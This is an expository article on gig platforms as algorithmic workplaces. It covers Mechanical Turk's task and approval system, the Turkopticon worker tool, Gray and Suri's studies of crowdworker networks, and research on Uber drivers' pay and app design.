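# Gig platforms as algorithmic workplaces: ghost work, ride-hailing drivers and the human labour behind AI

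## How platforms hire and pay through software, and Mechanical Turk to 2013

A gig platform is a company whose software matches customers with workers and sets the terms of the work. Workers take jobs one at a time and are paid for each, and the company does not call them employees. Research on these platforms has mostly covered two kinds of work. The first is small online tasks, such as labelling a photograph or typing out a receipt, for which Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known marketplace. The second is driving passengers in one's own car, especially for Uber. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, studied the people who do the online tasks, and Alex Rosenblat, an ethnographer of technology, studied the drivers.

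In a typing pool or a taxi garage, a supervisor assigned jobs, told people what they would earn, checked the results and dismissed those who did badly. On a ride-hailing platform, the app offers a trip to a nearby driver and a formula sets the fare. The driver's phone tracks the car's location, passengers rate the driver out of five stars, and a low average can lead the company to dismiss the driver by closing the account. On Mechanical Turk, the customers, whom Amazon called requesters, did more of the managing themselves. They set the price and judged the work, and Amazon's tools let them do both by program for thousands of people at once. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign and price work and to monitor, evaluate and dismiss workers. The phrase can mislead a little because people write all the rules, though they usually never meet the workers whose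 pay depends on them.

Platforms of both kinds have generally treated their workers as independent contractors, a status under which the law regards each worker as a separate small business selling a service. In the United States, a contractor has no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance from the company that supplies the work, and pays for their own car or computer. Platforms write this status into the terms workers must accept before starting, and whether courts should uphold it has long been disputed.

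A second idea, invisible work, comes from sociology. Arlene Kaplan Daniels argued in a 1987 essay of that name that people ordinarily count as work only what someone does in public and for pay, and so overlook housework, volunteering and the effort of keeping other people comfortable, most of which women do. Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss applied the idea to the study of computer systems in 1999. They pointed out that a nurse may be visible while much of the nurse's work never appears in the hospital's records, whereas a household sees the floor a domestic servant has cleaned but overlooks the servant. They also warned that making work visible can expose the worker to closer surveillance. Mechanical Turk resembles the servant's case, since the requester saw the answer but saw the worker only as a string of letters and numbers.

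Most of what researchers know about these jobs from the worker's side comes from interviews, fieldwork (long stretches spent among the people being studied) and the forums where workers talk to one another. These methods are good for tracing how a rejected task leads, step by step, to a month without decent work. They also show what the work means to people, and how differently two people can see the same job. They are poor for measuring how common an experience is, because people who post on forums are more involved than people who don't, and perhaps angrier, and interviewees are all people willing to talk. If twenty drivers tell the same story, it is probably true of them, but it might be true of a tenth of all drivers or of most. Finding out takes a random sample or the company's own records, which companies seldom share.

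### One task, from posting to payment

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in November 2005 and shut it permanently on 30 September 2026. Former worker Krista Pawloski confirmed the closure two weeks later in the In These Times article *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*.

Mechanical Turk began as a way to find duplicate product entries in Amazon's own catalogue, according to *Operating an employer reputation system* (Silberman and Irani, 2016). Different vendors uploaded entries for the same product, shoppers saw the duplicates, and Amazon's engineers could not write a program that found them reliably. The engineers instead built a website where Amazon staff could pick out duplicates in spare moments. Amazon later opened it to outside workers and customers and added a way to pay. The service was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden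 inside, and Amazon's slogan for it was "artificial artificial intelligence".

Firms sent piecework to people's homes before Mechanical Turk existed. Irani and Silberman (2013), in *Turkopticon*, describe an American firm that sent home workers cards with names on them and paid them per card to find the telephone numbers. A court held in 1985 that these workers were employees. Mechanical Turk let software do the hiring. It did this through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program normally uses to call on another. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented Mechanical Turk to an audience at MIT in 2006 as "human-as-a-service".

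A requester with a hundred thousand photographs to tag, for example, uses a program that sends Amazon a command to create each task (Amazon's term was "Human Intelligence Task", or HIT), with a form for the answer, a price, a time limit and conditions on who may take it. The conditions can cover the worker's country and the number and share of the worker's past tasks that requesters approved. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*, a guide for requesters, explains that by default workers who fail a condition can still see the task but cannot accept it. A stricter setting removes the task from their lists.

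Most tasks on Mechanical Turk paid less than 50 cents. In a sample of listings that Silberman and Irani give, one requester offers 136,725 tasks at four cents each for finding pictures of estate agents. As of early 2016, Amazon charged requesters a further 20 to 45% of the payment. Workers browsed a list that showed ten groups of tasks per page, previewed a task, and had a set time to finish it once they accepted. They often returned tasks unpaid when the form turned out to be broken or the job was far longer than it looked.

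Software often then checked the work without human involvement. Silberman and Irani describe one arrangement in which the program posts the same photograph twice, for two workers. If their answers match, it pays both. If they differ, it posts the photograph a third time, perhaps at a higher price and only for workers with some earned qualification, and pays the two who agree. The worker who disagrees gets nothing, because the program treats disagreement as error. Other requesters slipped in test items whose answers they already knew.

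Majority voting is cheap and mostly sensible, but it makes a worker's pay depend on other workers' answers. On a yes-or-no question, a worker who is always right and is one of the first two to answer goes unpaid whenever the other worker and the tie-breaker are both wrong. If those two make mistakes independently and are each right nine times in ten, this happens to one in a hundred of the accurate worker's answers. If they are each right only three times in four, it happens to one in sixteen, and the accurate worker has fewer than 94% of tasks approved. Real mistakes are not independent. A misleading photograph misleads most people in the same way, so a careful worker who judges it correctly is more likely to be outvoted.

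Workers were paid once their work was approved. If a requester did nothing, Amazon's system approved the work automatically after a delay that the requester had chosen, up to 30 days. If a requester rejected the work, the worker got no pay, but the requester could still keep and use the answer because the site's terms gave requesters the rights to everything workers submitted. The rejection form required a reason but accepted "X" or a full stop. Under its terms, Amazon took no part in disputes. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* recommends rejecting only workers who clearly made no effort, and calls it inappropriate to penalise somebody for misreading unclear instructions, but a requester who ignored this advice still kept both the money and the work. Silberman and Irani argue that the rejection button in effect legalised wage theft, because nobody could tell a dishonest rejection from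 an ordinary use of the feature.

Requesters also had a problem, because some workers clicked through tasks at random. Silberman and Irani accept that the threat of rejection limited this fairly well. Panos Ipeirotis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in 2010 that Mechanical Turk had become what economists call a market for lemons. Requesters who cannot tell careful workers from careless ones offer a price that suits the average worker. Careful workers then leave, the average quality drops, and the price falls with it. Ipeirotis saw the same problem among workers, who avoided all new requesters, including honest ones, after a few bad experiences. He later thought that changes to the site had improved matters, though Silberman and Irani doubt that workers felt much of the improvement.

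A worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester. Dahn Tamir, who ran large batches of tasks, told Irani that the time spent looking at such an email cost more than the task had paid. The head of a crowdsourcing start-up said his team took a burst of complaints as a sign that the checking program needed adjustment. The team would adjust the program but rarely changed the decisions already made. Irani and Silberman called this "algorithmic management", two years before the study of ride-hailing drivers by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues that is usually credited with the term.

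### The approval rate

A rejection often harmed a worker more by lowering their approval rate than by withholding a few cents of pay. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a reference page for programmers, defines this rate as the percentage of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters approved. Requesters used it to restrict who could take their tasks, and Amazon's example sets the threshold at 95%.

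A worker with 190 of 200 tasks accepted has an acceptance rate of exactly 95%. One more rejection lowers it to 190 of 201, or 94.5%, and the worker then needs 19 acceptances in a row to return to 95%, at 209 of 220. The same is true of any worker at exactly 95%, because that rate requires 19 accepted tasks for every rejected one. Where a requester asks for 99%, a worker at that threshold needs 99 acceptances in a row to make up for one rejection.

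Requesters could also reject work in bulk. Sherry Stanley, a worker in West Virginia, did about 80 tasks for one requester, completed a few surveys, and then found more than 80 rejections on her account page. Irani (2025) reprints her story in a chapter also titled *Turkopticon*. Eighty rejections would reduce the worker in the example to 190 approvals out of 280, about 68%, and it would take 1,520 accepted tasks with no further rejections to get back to 95%. For somebody with 99,000 approvals out of 100,000, the same 80 rejections would only lower the rate from 99% to about 98.9%. The rule therefore hurt people with short records most, and Irani describes how they had to take the worst-paid tasks to rebuild their rate.

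Amazon shielded complete beginners by showing a 100% approval rate for every worker with fewer than 100 submitted tasks, reasoning that a rate based on so few means little. But in the same passage, it told requesters they could exclude these workers by also requiring a minimum number of approved tasks. Amazon stored the rate as a whole number without publishing a rounding rule, so a worker at 94.5% may have met or missed a 95% minimum. It also described the rate inconsistently, in one place as covering all of a worker's submissions and in another as covering only those to the requester in question. Irani writes of a single rate that followed workers from job to job.

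### Who the workers were, and who could see them

The first studies of the workers were surveys, which researchers posted on Mechanical Turk as paid tasks. Irani and Silberman cite these surveys for the figure that 46.8% of workers lived in the United States. *Who Are the Crowdworkers?*, a 2010 survey on which they both worked, found that a mainly American workforce with moderate incomes was becoming more international, with many young and well-educated Indians. By 2015 this shift had reversed, and about three quarters of active workers were in the United States. The size of the workforce was also uncertain. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers in 2011, while outside estimates that Silberman and Irani collected put the number of active workers at around 50,000 and the number a single laboratory could reach at about 7,300.

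People's reasons for doing the work varied just as much. A sizeable minority in the surveys used the money to pay household bills, while others did tasks for fun or out of boredom, sometimes while at another job. Workers who knew the site well earned a few dollars an hour. Amazon's supporters have often defended the site by saying that nobody meant it to provide a full-time job. But illness kept Kauffman (2026) at home from 2015, and Mechanical Turk became her full-time job. She writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that she had "no meaningful choice". Both can be right about different people, and a survey that reaches only workers who happen to pick up survey tasks is a weak guide to how many fall into each group.

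Irani and Silberman argue that Amazon, by putting workers behind web forms and an API, helped requesters see themselves as builders of new technology and forget that they were also employers, responsible for working conditions. This is plausible, because programmers routinely rent computing power over the internet without knowing which machine they are using or who maintains it, and Amazon sold human labour in the same catalogue, next to data storage. The answers came back in the same form as any other output, and people in the industry spoke of "the Human API". Users stop noticing infrastructure when it works well, and here the infrastructure was made of people. In *The Cultural Work of Microwork* (2013), Irani went further, arguing that keeping the low-status labour out of sight let programmers go on thinking of their own workplaces as free of hierarchy.

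Irani interviewed four requesters at length, talked informally with many more, and attended one large industry conference and two smaller meetups. This evidence, together with the marketing language, is enough to establish that the attitude existed and that the site's design encouraged it, but not how many requesters shared it. Some clearly did not. Some requesters introduced themselves on the workers' forums and answered complaints there, and one of the largest helped build the tool that workers used against bad requesters.

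### Turkopticon

That tool grew out of a paid task Irani posted in 2008, which asked workers to write their own "Bill of Rights". Of the 67 who answered, 35 said requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, 26 wanted faster payment, 14 mentioned fair pay in general terms, and only 7 asked for a minimum wage or a minimum price per task. Irani and Silberman chose a provocative question to get fuller answers, and they acknowledge that they began with a bias against this kind of work, so 35 out of 67 should not be read as an estimate of how common unfair rejection was. Some answers were unexpected. Several workers asked for a union, and several others said without being asked that they disliked unions.

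The narrower, more practical common ground was that a requester could check a worker's record before letting the worker take a task, while the worker could find out almost nothing about the requester. Economists call this an information asymmetry. In January 2009, Irani and Silberman launched Turkopticon, a browser extension that put a button beside each requester's name in Amazon's list of tasks. Hovering over the button showed other workers' average ratings of that requester for communication, generosity, fairness and promptness, with a link to written comments. The name plays on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates can never tell whether the guard is looking, because Turkopticon was meant to make requesters feel watched. The site partly masked reviewers' email addresses to protect them from retaliation.

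Turkopticon needed reviews to be useful, and Dolores Labs, a company that ran tasks on Mechanical Turk for other firms, paid workers to write the first 300. The company's co-founder, Lukas Biewald, believed that better information would make the market fairer and that his company would look good as a result, while Irani and Silberman wanted to draw attention to exploitation. Dolores Labs later renamed itself CrowdFlower, and by 2016 it had more low ratings on Turkopticon than any other requester.

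Workers had installed the tool more than 7,000 times by the time of the 2013 paper. By January 2016, about 35,000 people were using it, and it held 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. The best evidence that it had an effect comes from a 2014 experiment by the economists Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov, which Silberman and Irani report but call ethically fraught. Effective wages were about 40% higher with requesters who had good ratings than with those who had neutral or bad ones, so the ratings were informative. Requesters with good ratings also attracted workers at nearly twice the rate of those with bad ratings, so workers were acting on the ratings. One requester told Silberman and Irani that a bad reputation on Turkopticon made it practically impossible to find people who would do good work.

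The ratings had weaknesses. A worker in India might find two dollars an hour generous while one in Ohio found it insulting, and the site averaged their scores together. It could not check that a reviewer had ever worked for the requester, or was a worker at all, and some requesters reviewed themselves. Some workers reportedly threatened bad reviews to get paid for work that both sides knew was poor. One worker posted a graduate student's personal details under a review, and the student then received threatening messages, dozens of them on some days. The student had blocked workers from taking a survey twice, a normal precaution in research, without knowing that Amazon might warn them about suspension.

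More important, a Turkopticon rating could steer workers away from a bad requester but could not reverse a rejection or raise a price. Amazon had every requester's exact rejection rate and could have shown it beside each task. At least one worker asked it to, but Silberman and Irani report that it had not done so by early 2016. In a Q&A on the website of the German metalworkers' union IG Metall, Turkopticon's makers wrote that they had hoped to shame Amazon into building its own ratings, but that its executives instead said "the community handles the problems". Irani and Silberman had already conceded in 2013 that their tool, by making Mechanical Turk safer to use, also helped legitimise it. Workers also could not simply agree on a minimum price among themselves because, as Irani notes, American antitrust law treats contractors as companies, and companies that agree on prices risk being charged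 with price fixing.

From 2019 Irani handed the project over to workers, who turned it into a campaigning organisation and made mass rejections their first target. They gathered a few thousand signatures and met Amazon's managers over three years, but did not win a change in the rules. In 2022 a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Six months later Amazon admitted the rejections were a mistake but refused to compensate the workers for the roughly $700 in lost pay or the harm to their approval rates.

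## Gray and Suri's field study of crowdworkers, 2013 to 2016

Turkopticon depended on people writing reviews for workers they would probably never meet, but many of the computer scientists who hired through Mechanical Turk still thought of its workforce as a mass of separate individuals. Siddharth Suri was one of them. He told GeekWire in 2019 that he started using the site in 2008, as a researcher at Yahoo, because he wanted to run experiments on cooperation and Yahoo had no undergraduates to run them on. He and his colleagues were soon running experiments with hundreds of workers at once. Whenever he presented the results, someone asked who the workers were, and he could offer only demographic statistics.

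Mary Gray had asked a similar question of people who hired crowdworkers, who pick small paid tasks from an open list online. The answers ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?", according to *Ghost Work* (2019), Gray and Suri's book from the project. In 2012, shortly after Suri joined Microsoft Research, Gray suggested that they study the workers together. According to their slides, titled *Crowdwork*, Gray, the anthropologist, would learn what she could by talking to workers, while Suri, the computer scientist, would learn what he could by using the API.

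The API did not show requesters whether a worker had help or knew anyone else who did the same job. It also gave workers no way to talk to one another, so platform builders and requesters assumed that workers didn't communicate. Both groups treated workers as interchangeable because anyone who met a task's conditions could take it.

Requesters relied on this assumption whenever they checked work by comparing two people's answers. If two workers are each right nine times in ten on yes-or-no questions and work separately, they will agree on a wrong answer once in a hundred questions. If one copies the other, that rises to once in ten, and each time the checking program will accept the wrong answer and pay them both. Pollsters and psychologists who used Mechanical Turk had a similar problem, because they analysed each response as if it came from a separate person who had not discussed the questions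 with anyone.

### Four platforms

*The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) is the main report on the fieldwork. Gray and Suri wrote it with two researchers based in India, Syed Shoaib Ali and Deepti Kulkarni. They compared four platforms, from marketplaces that left workers to themselves to companies that organised them into teams, to see whether workers' behaviour depended on how much support a platform gave them.

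The two hands-off marketplaces were Mechanical Turk and the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS). Microsoft built UHRS for its own teams, which used it to collect labels and test products, above all the company's search engine. *How Many Workers to Ask?*, a 2014 paper on quality control, uses 250,000 answers that 3,000 UHRS workers gave on just 20 tasks. Microsoft recruited these workers through outside firms rather than on an open site. According to Clickworker's *A Guide to UHRS* (2016), applicants had to pass an assessment, which included an English test, before they could see any work. The tasks included scoring search results and comparing voice recordings.

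LeadGenius, a start-up, found company information and sales contacts for business clients. According to Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (2019), new workers began with a 90-day trial and then had to work at least 20 hours a week. Workers on the same job could talk in a live chat, and the company paid team leaders to check work and answer questions. Amara, a non-profit site, captioned and translated videos, most famously TED talks. Some of its translators were volunteers and others were paid. Amara gave them short captioning exercises to judge their skill and then put them in small teams under a lead translator.

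### Reaching workers who avoid surveys

Gray and her colleagues did their fieldwork from July 2013 to April 2015, beginning with a survey that they also used to recruit people for interviews. They posted it on Mechanical Turk as a separate task, as earlier researchers had done with their own surveys, but they also placed it inside ordinary work. For example, a worker who had just sorted ten emails into categories would see a link offering a bonus for answering some questions. The researchers did the same with image-labelling tasks.

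This was a clever way to reach workers who would never open a survey in the task list. But they still had to accept the offer, and people who sort emails or label images are not a random sample of crowdworkers. The paper does not compare the two groups' answers, so it is hard to tell how much difference the method made. The method was also impossible on UHRS, where outside firms managed the workers and the researchers could not attach a bonus to a task. For LeadGenius and Amara, the researchers relied on the platforms' owners to send out the survey, with a promise that managers would not see the replies.

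Workers in India and the United States completed 1,364 surveys. Of these respondents, 684 used UHRS, 451 Mechanical Turk, 188 LeadGenius and 168 Amara, with some using more than one. The team then interviewed 118 workers in India, mostly in homes, cafés and parks. The interviews lasted one to three hours, and each participant received the equivalent of $15 for time they could have spent earning. The researchers also watched most of them work. Sixty-two of the interviewees worked on Mechanical Turk, 33 on UHRS, 21 on LeadGenius and only two on Amara, so the paper's account of Amara rests mainly on the survey and on how the company organised its teams.

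Gray spent six months in India, and two research assistants were there for the full 18 months of interviews and observation. The team spent an average of 40 hours a week with a core group of 40 workers and went with them to cricket grounds, bazaars, mosques and temples. That averages only about an hour per worker per week, but the visits continued long enough that workers let the researchers see habits they were slightly embarrassed about.

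Workers kept mentioning other workers in interviews, so the researchers designed ways to count how often workers collaborated. They would not have thought to measure collaboration without the interviews, according to Kaiser's article on Microsoft's website, *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions*.

### What workers did for one another

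Gray and colleagues sort the help that workers gave one another into three kinds. The first was help with getting an account and getting paid, which many people in India could not manage alone. Mechanical Turk rejected Joseph, a 22-year-old student in Kerala, because his identity papers showed an old address. He bought an account from an agency, but it was soon suspended. He then found a man on Facebook who lived two hours' drive away and had an account he no longer used. Joseph worked under this man's name. The man deposited Amazon's paper cheques in his own bank account, kept 20% of the earnings and transferred the rest, about 20,000 rupees ($330) a month, to Joseph.

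Joseph considered this man a "work friend", and the paper counts the arrangement as collaboration, but Joseph also paid a fifth of his income for access that a worker with the right papers already had. Other cases were closer to kindness. Kumuda, a 34-year-old computer trainer, had lost money to fake outsourcing firms before finding Mechanical Turk, and her friends joined because she could tell them it was safe. In both countries, about a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed had come to the site through a friend.

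Workers also told one another about good tasks and trustworthy requesters. Fareed, a man in his late twenties in Hyderabad, supported his family through Mechanical Turk while his father and uncles pressed him to work as a driver in the Gulf. At first requesters often rejected his work, because he did not know which of them to avoid or what their instructions meant. A childhood neighbour, Zafar, taught him both, and later encouraged him to join online groups of Indian workers. When somebody in Fareed's circle saw good work, they rang the others and hung up before the call connected, which cost nothing. Everyone who saw the missed call hurried to a computer. Fareed estimated that about 150 friends took part.

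To find out whether others shared tasks like this, the researchers posted one on Mechanical Turk from 23 April to 28 May 2014. Workers marked their location on a world map and then said how they had found the task. Of the 4,856 responses, 41.3% came from people who had found it through an online forum and 36.0% from people who had searched the site. Participation came in bursts. Fewer than 50 people did the task in most eight-hour periods, but more than 200 did in a handful of them, and most of the big bursts coincided with forum posts about the task. On days when more than 100 people took part, 55.4% of them had found the task through forums, compared with 21.8% on quieter days.

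This is good evidence that forums could bring a crowd to a task within hours. It is weaker evidence about ordinary tasks, because this one paid unusually well and people post about tasks like that. It paid 25 cents for less than a minute's work, or more than $15 an hour, on a site where experienced workers made a few dollars an hour. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages may depend on the task they chose.

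Some workers went further and did the work together. Poonam and Sanjay, a married couple near Chandigarh who worked on UHRS, admitted, "somewhat sheepishly", that they passed tasks to each other. She took language tasks, such as judging search queries, and he took visual ones because he worked in graphic design. Kali, a 43-year-old former electrical engineer, asked her sons whether search terms counted as adult content because they knew slang that she didn't. Microsoft would have recorded the family's judgments as those of one worker. When asked how to improve the platform, Kali wanted the company to "open an office so that I can meet my co-workers!"

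The survey suggests that help of this kind was much less common than the interviews imply. When workers did not understand instructions, about 5% usually asked on a forum or blog, another 5% asked a friend or relative who did the same work, and the other nine in ten did something else. The question covers only confusing instructions, so it would miss a couple who routinely divide up their tasks, but it provides the paper's only figure for how often people helped each other with the work itself.

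The researchers found relatively little collaboration on UHRS and suggest that the outside firms may be the reason. Each firm had its own discussion board, so workers had few ways to meet people from other firms. At LeadGenius and Amara, workers already had teammates and team leaders they could ask. Gray and colleagues recommend that platforms separate tasks that people may work on together, such as checking an address, from those that need independent answers, such as surveys and examples for training software. They also recommend that platforms pay workers for mentoring and encouraging others, which Fareed's neighbour did for free.

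### Counting the ties

Another group of researchers had already noticed workers helping one another, first while spending hundreds of hours reading posts on the TurkerNation forum and then in interviews with 35 Indian workers. None of this work could show what share of the workforce was in touch with other workers. Amazon did not know either, because the contacts took place outside its site. Yin, Gray and colleagues therefore paid workers to map their own contacts in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016).

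Their task paid $1 and took about ten minutes. Each worker made up a nickname, answered nine questions about themselves and their work on the site, and wrote a few words about why they did that work. The instructions then asked them to pause and swap nicknames with any other workers they knew, by phone, by message or in person. Finally, they saw a diagram of everyone who had done the task so far, and could add a tie to another person by typing that person's nickname. The diagram hid strangers' nicknames, so a worker could hardly add a tie without having been in contact with the other person. The researchers did not pay per tie, because that would have rewarded workers for adding people they barely knew. Everyone got a private link they could use later to add or remove ties.

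The task ran in August and September 2015 and was so popular that the researchers' account ran out of money for two days. In all, 10,354 workers completed it. Yin and colleagues call this close to a census of active workers, because an earlier study had estimated that seven research laboratories using Mechanical Turk drew on a combined pool of about 11,800 people. But that pool included only people who took part in research. Other estimates put the number of active workers on the whole site at around 50,000, which would mean the task reached about a fifth of them.

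Of the 10,354 workers, 1,389 (13.4%) had at least one tie. They reported 5,268 ties among themselves. Half of them had no more than two ties, but the average was 7.6 because a few had many more, including one with 321. The largest cluster, in which anyone could reach anyone else through a chain of contacts, contained 994 people. The next largest had 49, and 117 clusters had only two.

Nine in ten ties involved contact through forums. Users of a Reddit page for sharing well-paid tasks talked almost only about tasks, and were about ten times as likely to have a tie with somebody who did the mapping task on the same day as with somebody who did it on another day. The page seems to have been a noticeboard for whoever was online. TurkerNation users, by contrast, were more likely to know one another's friends and to talk about their daily lives, and they more often came back on a later day to add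 somebody they had missed.

Yin and colleagues also compared workers who had ties with those who had none:

| | At least one tie | No ties |
|---|---|---|
| On Mechanical Turk for more than a year | 54.9% | 45.9% |
| Used at least one forum | 83.0% | 55.5% |
| Held Amazon's "Masters" status | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| Average approval rate | 98.6% | 97.4% |

Amazon gave some workers Masters status without publishing its criteria, and requesters could reserve tasks for those workers. On average, requesters rejected 2.6% of an unconnected worker's work and 1.4% of a connected worker's. Many requesters set a minimum approval rate in the high nineties, so a difference of one point could decide how much work somebody could see or accept.

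Connected workers also tended to find the mapping task sooner than those with fewer ties. The researchers left the days of two small test runs out of this comparison because they had told TurkerNation about those runs in advance. They speculate that connected workers might take the best-paid tasks before anybody else hears of them. If so, the help Fareed's friends gave one another came partly at the expense of workers who had nobody to ring them.

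None of this shows that ties made workers more successful. A friend's warning about a bad requester would prevent some rejections, as it did for Fareed. But successful workers also stay longer, which gives them more time to meet others, and someone who badly needs the money may both work more carefully and spend evenings on forums. The researchers say their data cannot separate these explanations.

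### Whether the crowd is a network

Of the 10,354 workers Yin and colleagues studied, 8,965 (86.6%) reported no tie to anyone. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a large share of workers appear to be independent, but their title leaves a different impression, as does their conclusion that "the crowd is not a collection of independent workers" but a network.

The count probably misses many contacts, because a worker whose friend was asleep or never did the task had nobody to swap nicknames with unless the worker came back later. It may also include a few contacts that the task itself created. Forum use matters more. More than half of the workers with no ties said they regularly used at least one forum, where they could follow other people's tips without contacting them. Together, the paper's figures imply that a little under 40% of all workers reported neither a tie nor regular forum use.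 Workers who only read forums were not choosing their tasks independently, though they were not collaborating in any strong sense.

The two findings could also be reconciled if connected workers do most of the work. In their book, Gray and Suri report that a small core of people on each platform completes most of the tasks, and they argue in the reader's guide that the most active workers are those who rely on one another. Suppose a fifth of workers do 80% of the tasks, and every connected worker belongs to that fifth. If connected workers, who are 13.4% of the total, do an average share of that group's work, they would complete a little over half of all tasks. Requesters would then deal mainly with people who knew other workers, even though most account holders knew nobody.

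This could well be true, but the network study did not measure how many tasks each person did. The nearest substitutes are length of membership and Masters status, and they support the explanation only weakly. Calculations from the table show that about 16% of those who had been on the site for more than a year had a tie, as did about 20% of those with Masters status. Both figures are above 13.4% but well short of a majority. Length of membership is a poor measure of activity, since somebody can keep an account for three years and use it twice, and Masters status may not be much better. For the explanation to work, the connected workers would have to be far more active than these figures suggest.

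The finding that holds up best is therefore that a requester could not safely treat answers from different accounts as coming from unconnected people, and a psychologist could not assume that participants had never heard of the experiment. This is an important correction to what Suri and his colleagues had believed. The evidence does not show that a typical worker had anything like Fareed's 150 friends.

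The two studies agree better about workers outside the United States, who made up only 12% of the people in the network study. They were slightly more likely than Americans to have a tie (16.0% against 13.1%), but those who were connected had about half as many ties each. More than three quarters of the connected pairs among them kept in touch one-to-one, such as by phone, by message or in person, and they talked about daily life much more often than American pairs did. Most belonged to small clusters outside the main one. This is close to what the interviewers saw in India, but it also suggests that the Indian fieldwork is a poor guide to American workers, who met mostly on forums. The team also interviewed Americans, 52 of them by Kaiser's count, but had not finished analysing those interviews in time for the 2016 paper. Gray and colleagues instead cite an unpublished study of TurkerNation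 that found the same kinds of help among workers in the United States.

The way the team found its interviewees is a bigger problem for the claim about collaboration. Some accepted an invitation at the end of the survey, but others came through referrals from workers or contacts on forums, and people recruited in those ways almost certainly knew other workers. The paper does not give the number recruited by each route. It also analyses only interviews and surveys conducted in English, although members of the team spoke some participants' first languages. This method was most likely to miss workers with weak English, who may have needed the most help from friends.

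Gray and Suri worked for Microsoft, which ran UHRS and relied on its workers. Neither paper reads like a defence of the company. Gray and colleagues report that UHRS workers, like those on Mechanical Turk, traded theories about why accounts were suspended because nobody would tell them, and they include Kali's request for an office. But both large mapping exercises took place on Amazon's platform, and there is no similar count of ties among UHRS workers. Researchers outside Microsoft would have found it hard to make one without help from the company or the firms that supplied its workers.

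## Rosenblat's research on Uber drivers, 2014 to 2018

Ride-hailing drivers, like the crowdworkers Gray and Suri studied, worked apart from one another and learned much of the job on forums. In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) at Carnegie Mellon University studied how drivers worked with an app in place of a manager. Later researchers usually credit them with the term "algorithmic management".

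Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities, only two of whom drove full time. They also interviewed 12 passengers and read 128 forum posts by drivers and 132 posts and other documents from the two companies. Most of the drivers were content to let the software choose their passengers. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the freedom to choose their hours made up for having no choice of passengers, or that the drivers had never known anything different. One man who also drove a yellow cab preferred the taxi system, which showed him every request and let him pick. He knew which districts produced airport trips at about four on a Thursday afternoon. This knowledge was little use to him on Uber and Lyft, because waiting in the right district did not guarantee a request from it.

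Surge pricing, a temporary rise in fares where requests exceed available drivers, had less effect than the companies intended. More than half of the drivers said it did not influence them. Prices rose and fell too quickly to act on, sometimes within seconds, and some drivers thought the increases were unfair to passengers. Drivers who understood the software could work around it. One had learned that the longer a driver waited, the wider the area from which Lyft would send him requests, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant ones. Others who wanted a break without losing an hourly bonus parked among other drivers' cars so that requests would go to someone else.

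### The forum study

Alex Rosenblat, of the New York research institute Data & Society, and Luke Stark, of New York University, were more critical of the same features. Rosenblat and Stark (2016) argue in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* that Uber controlled drivers' work while describing them as independent, and that it could do so largely because it knew things drivers did not. They read five driver forums from December 2014 to September 2015, one of which had about 5,100 members. They collected about 1,350 items, including screenshots of Uber's messages and drivers' emails with its support staff, and interviewed seven drivers in depth. They also examined the app's design and Uber's advertisements, contracts and public statements.

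Rosenblat and Stark warn that forum users may not be typical drivers, partly because some go there when something has gone wrong. The Awl's *The Uber Counterculture*, commenting on a draft of the study, described the forums as generally hostile to Uber. Rosenblat and Stark reply, in effect, that they were studying features of the system that could affect any driver who used it. This defence is reasonable for claims about what Uber did, since one screenshot can prove that it sent a certain message, but not for claims about how most drivers reacted, which even a large number of angry posts would not show.

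### Accepting a ride

When a passenger requested a car, a nearby driver had about 15 seconds to accept. The app showed where the passenger was waiting but not where they wanted to go or what the trip would pay. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said the map was zoomed in so far that a driver who didn't know the area could hardly judge even the pick-up point in time. Jason, a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, told Rosenblat and Stark that he might drive 15 minutes to take somebody half a mile.

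Drivers could decline requests, but not often. Uber expected them to accept 80 or 90% of requests and to cancel very few after accepting, no more than 5% in San Francisco in July 2015. Drivers who missed these targets risked deactivation, meaning their account could be suspended or closed. The blog post *Uber's 'Partner-Bosses'* (Rosenblat, 2016) describes a milder penalty, in which Uber locked drivers out of the app for 10 or 30 minutes after they declined too many rides. Ron, who drove in New Jersey and New York, wanted to refuse mid-afternoon trips to Kennedy airport, which he said paid $40 for three hours' work, but by the time he learned the destination, refusing would have counted as a cancellation.

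Short trips paid very little. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 "safe rides fee" and at least 20% of the remaining $4, which left the driver $3.20 to cover petrol, wear on the car and the drive to the passenger. Uber therefore kept $1.80, or 36% of the fare, although its nominal commission was 20%. With the same deductions, it would have kept $5.80 of a $25 fare, or about 23%. The fixed fee made short trips much worse for drivers, who could not tell which trips would be short.

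Uber argues that hiding destinations prevents discrimination by neighbourhood. Drivers who can see the address can refuse trips to districts they consider poor, dangerous or too far from the next fare, leaving residents with worse service. Rosenblat and Stark accept that hiding the destination can prevent this. The argument is strong for concealing the address but weaker for concealing the expected pay. A fare estimate would have warned Jason about the half-mile trip without naming a neighbourhood, although drivers might then have left people who needed short rides waiting. Hiding destinations also left other kinds of discrimination possible. Calo and Rosenblat (2017), in *The Taking Economy*, cite an experiment in Seattle and Boston in which passengers with African American first names waited longer for their cars.

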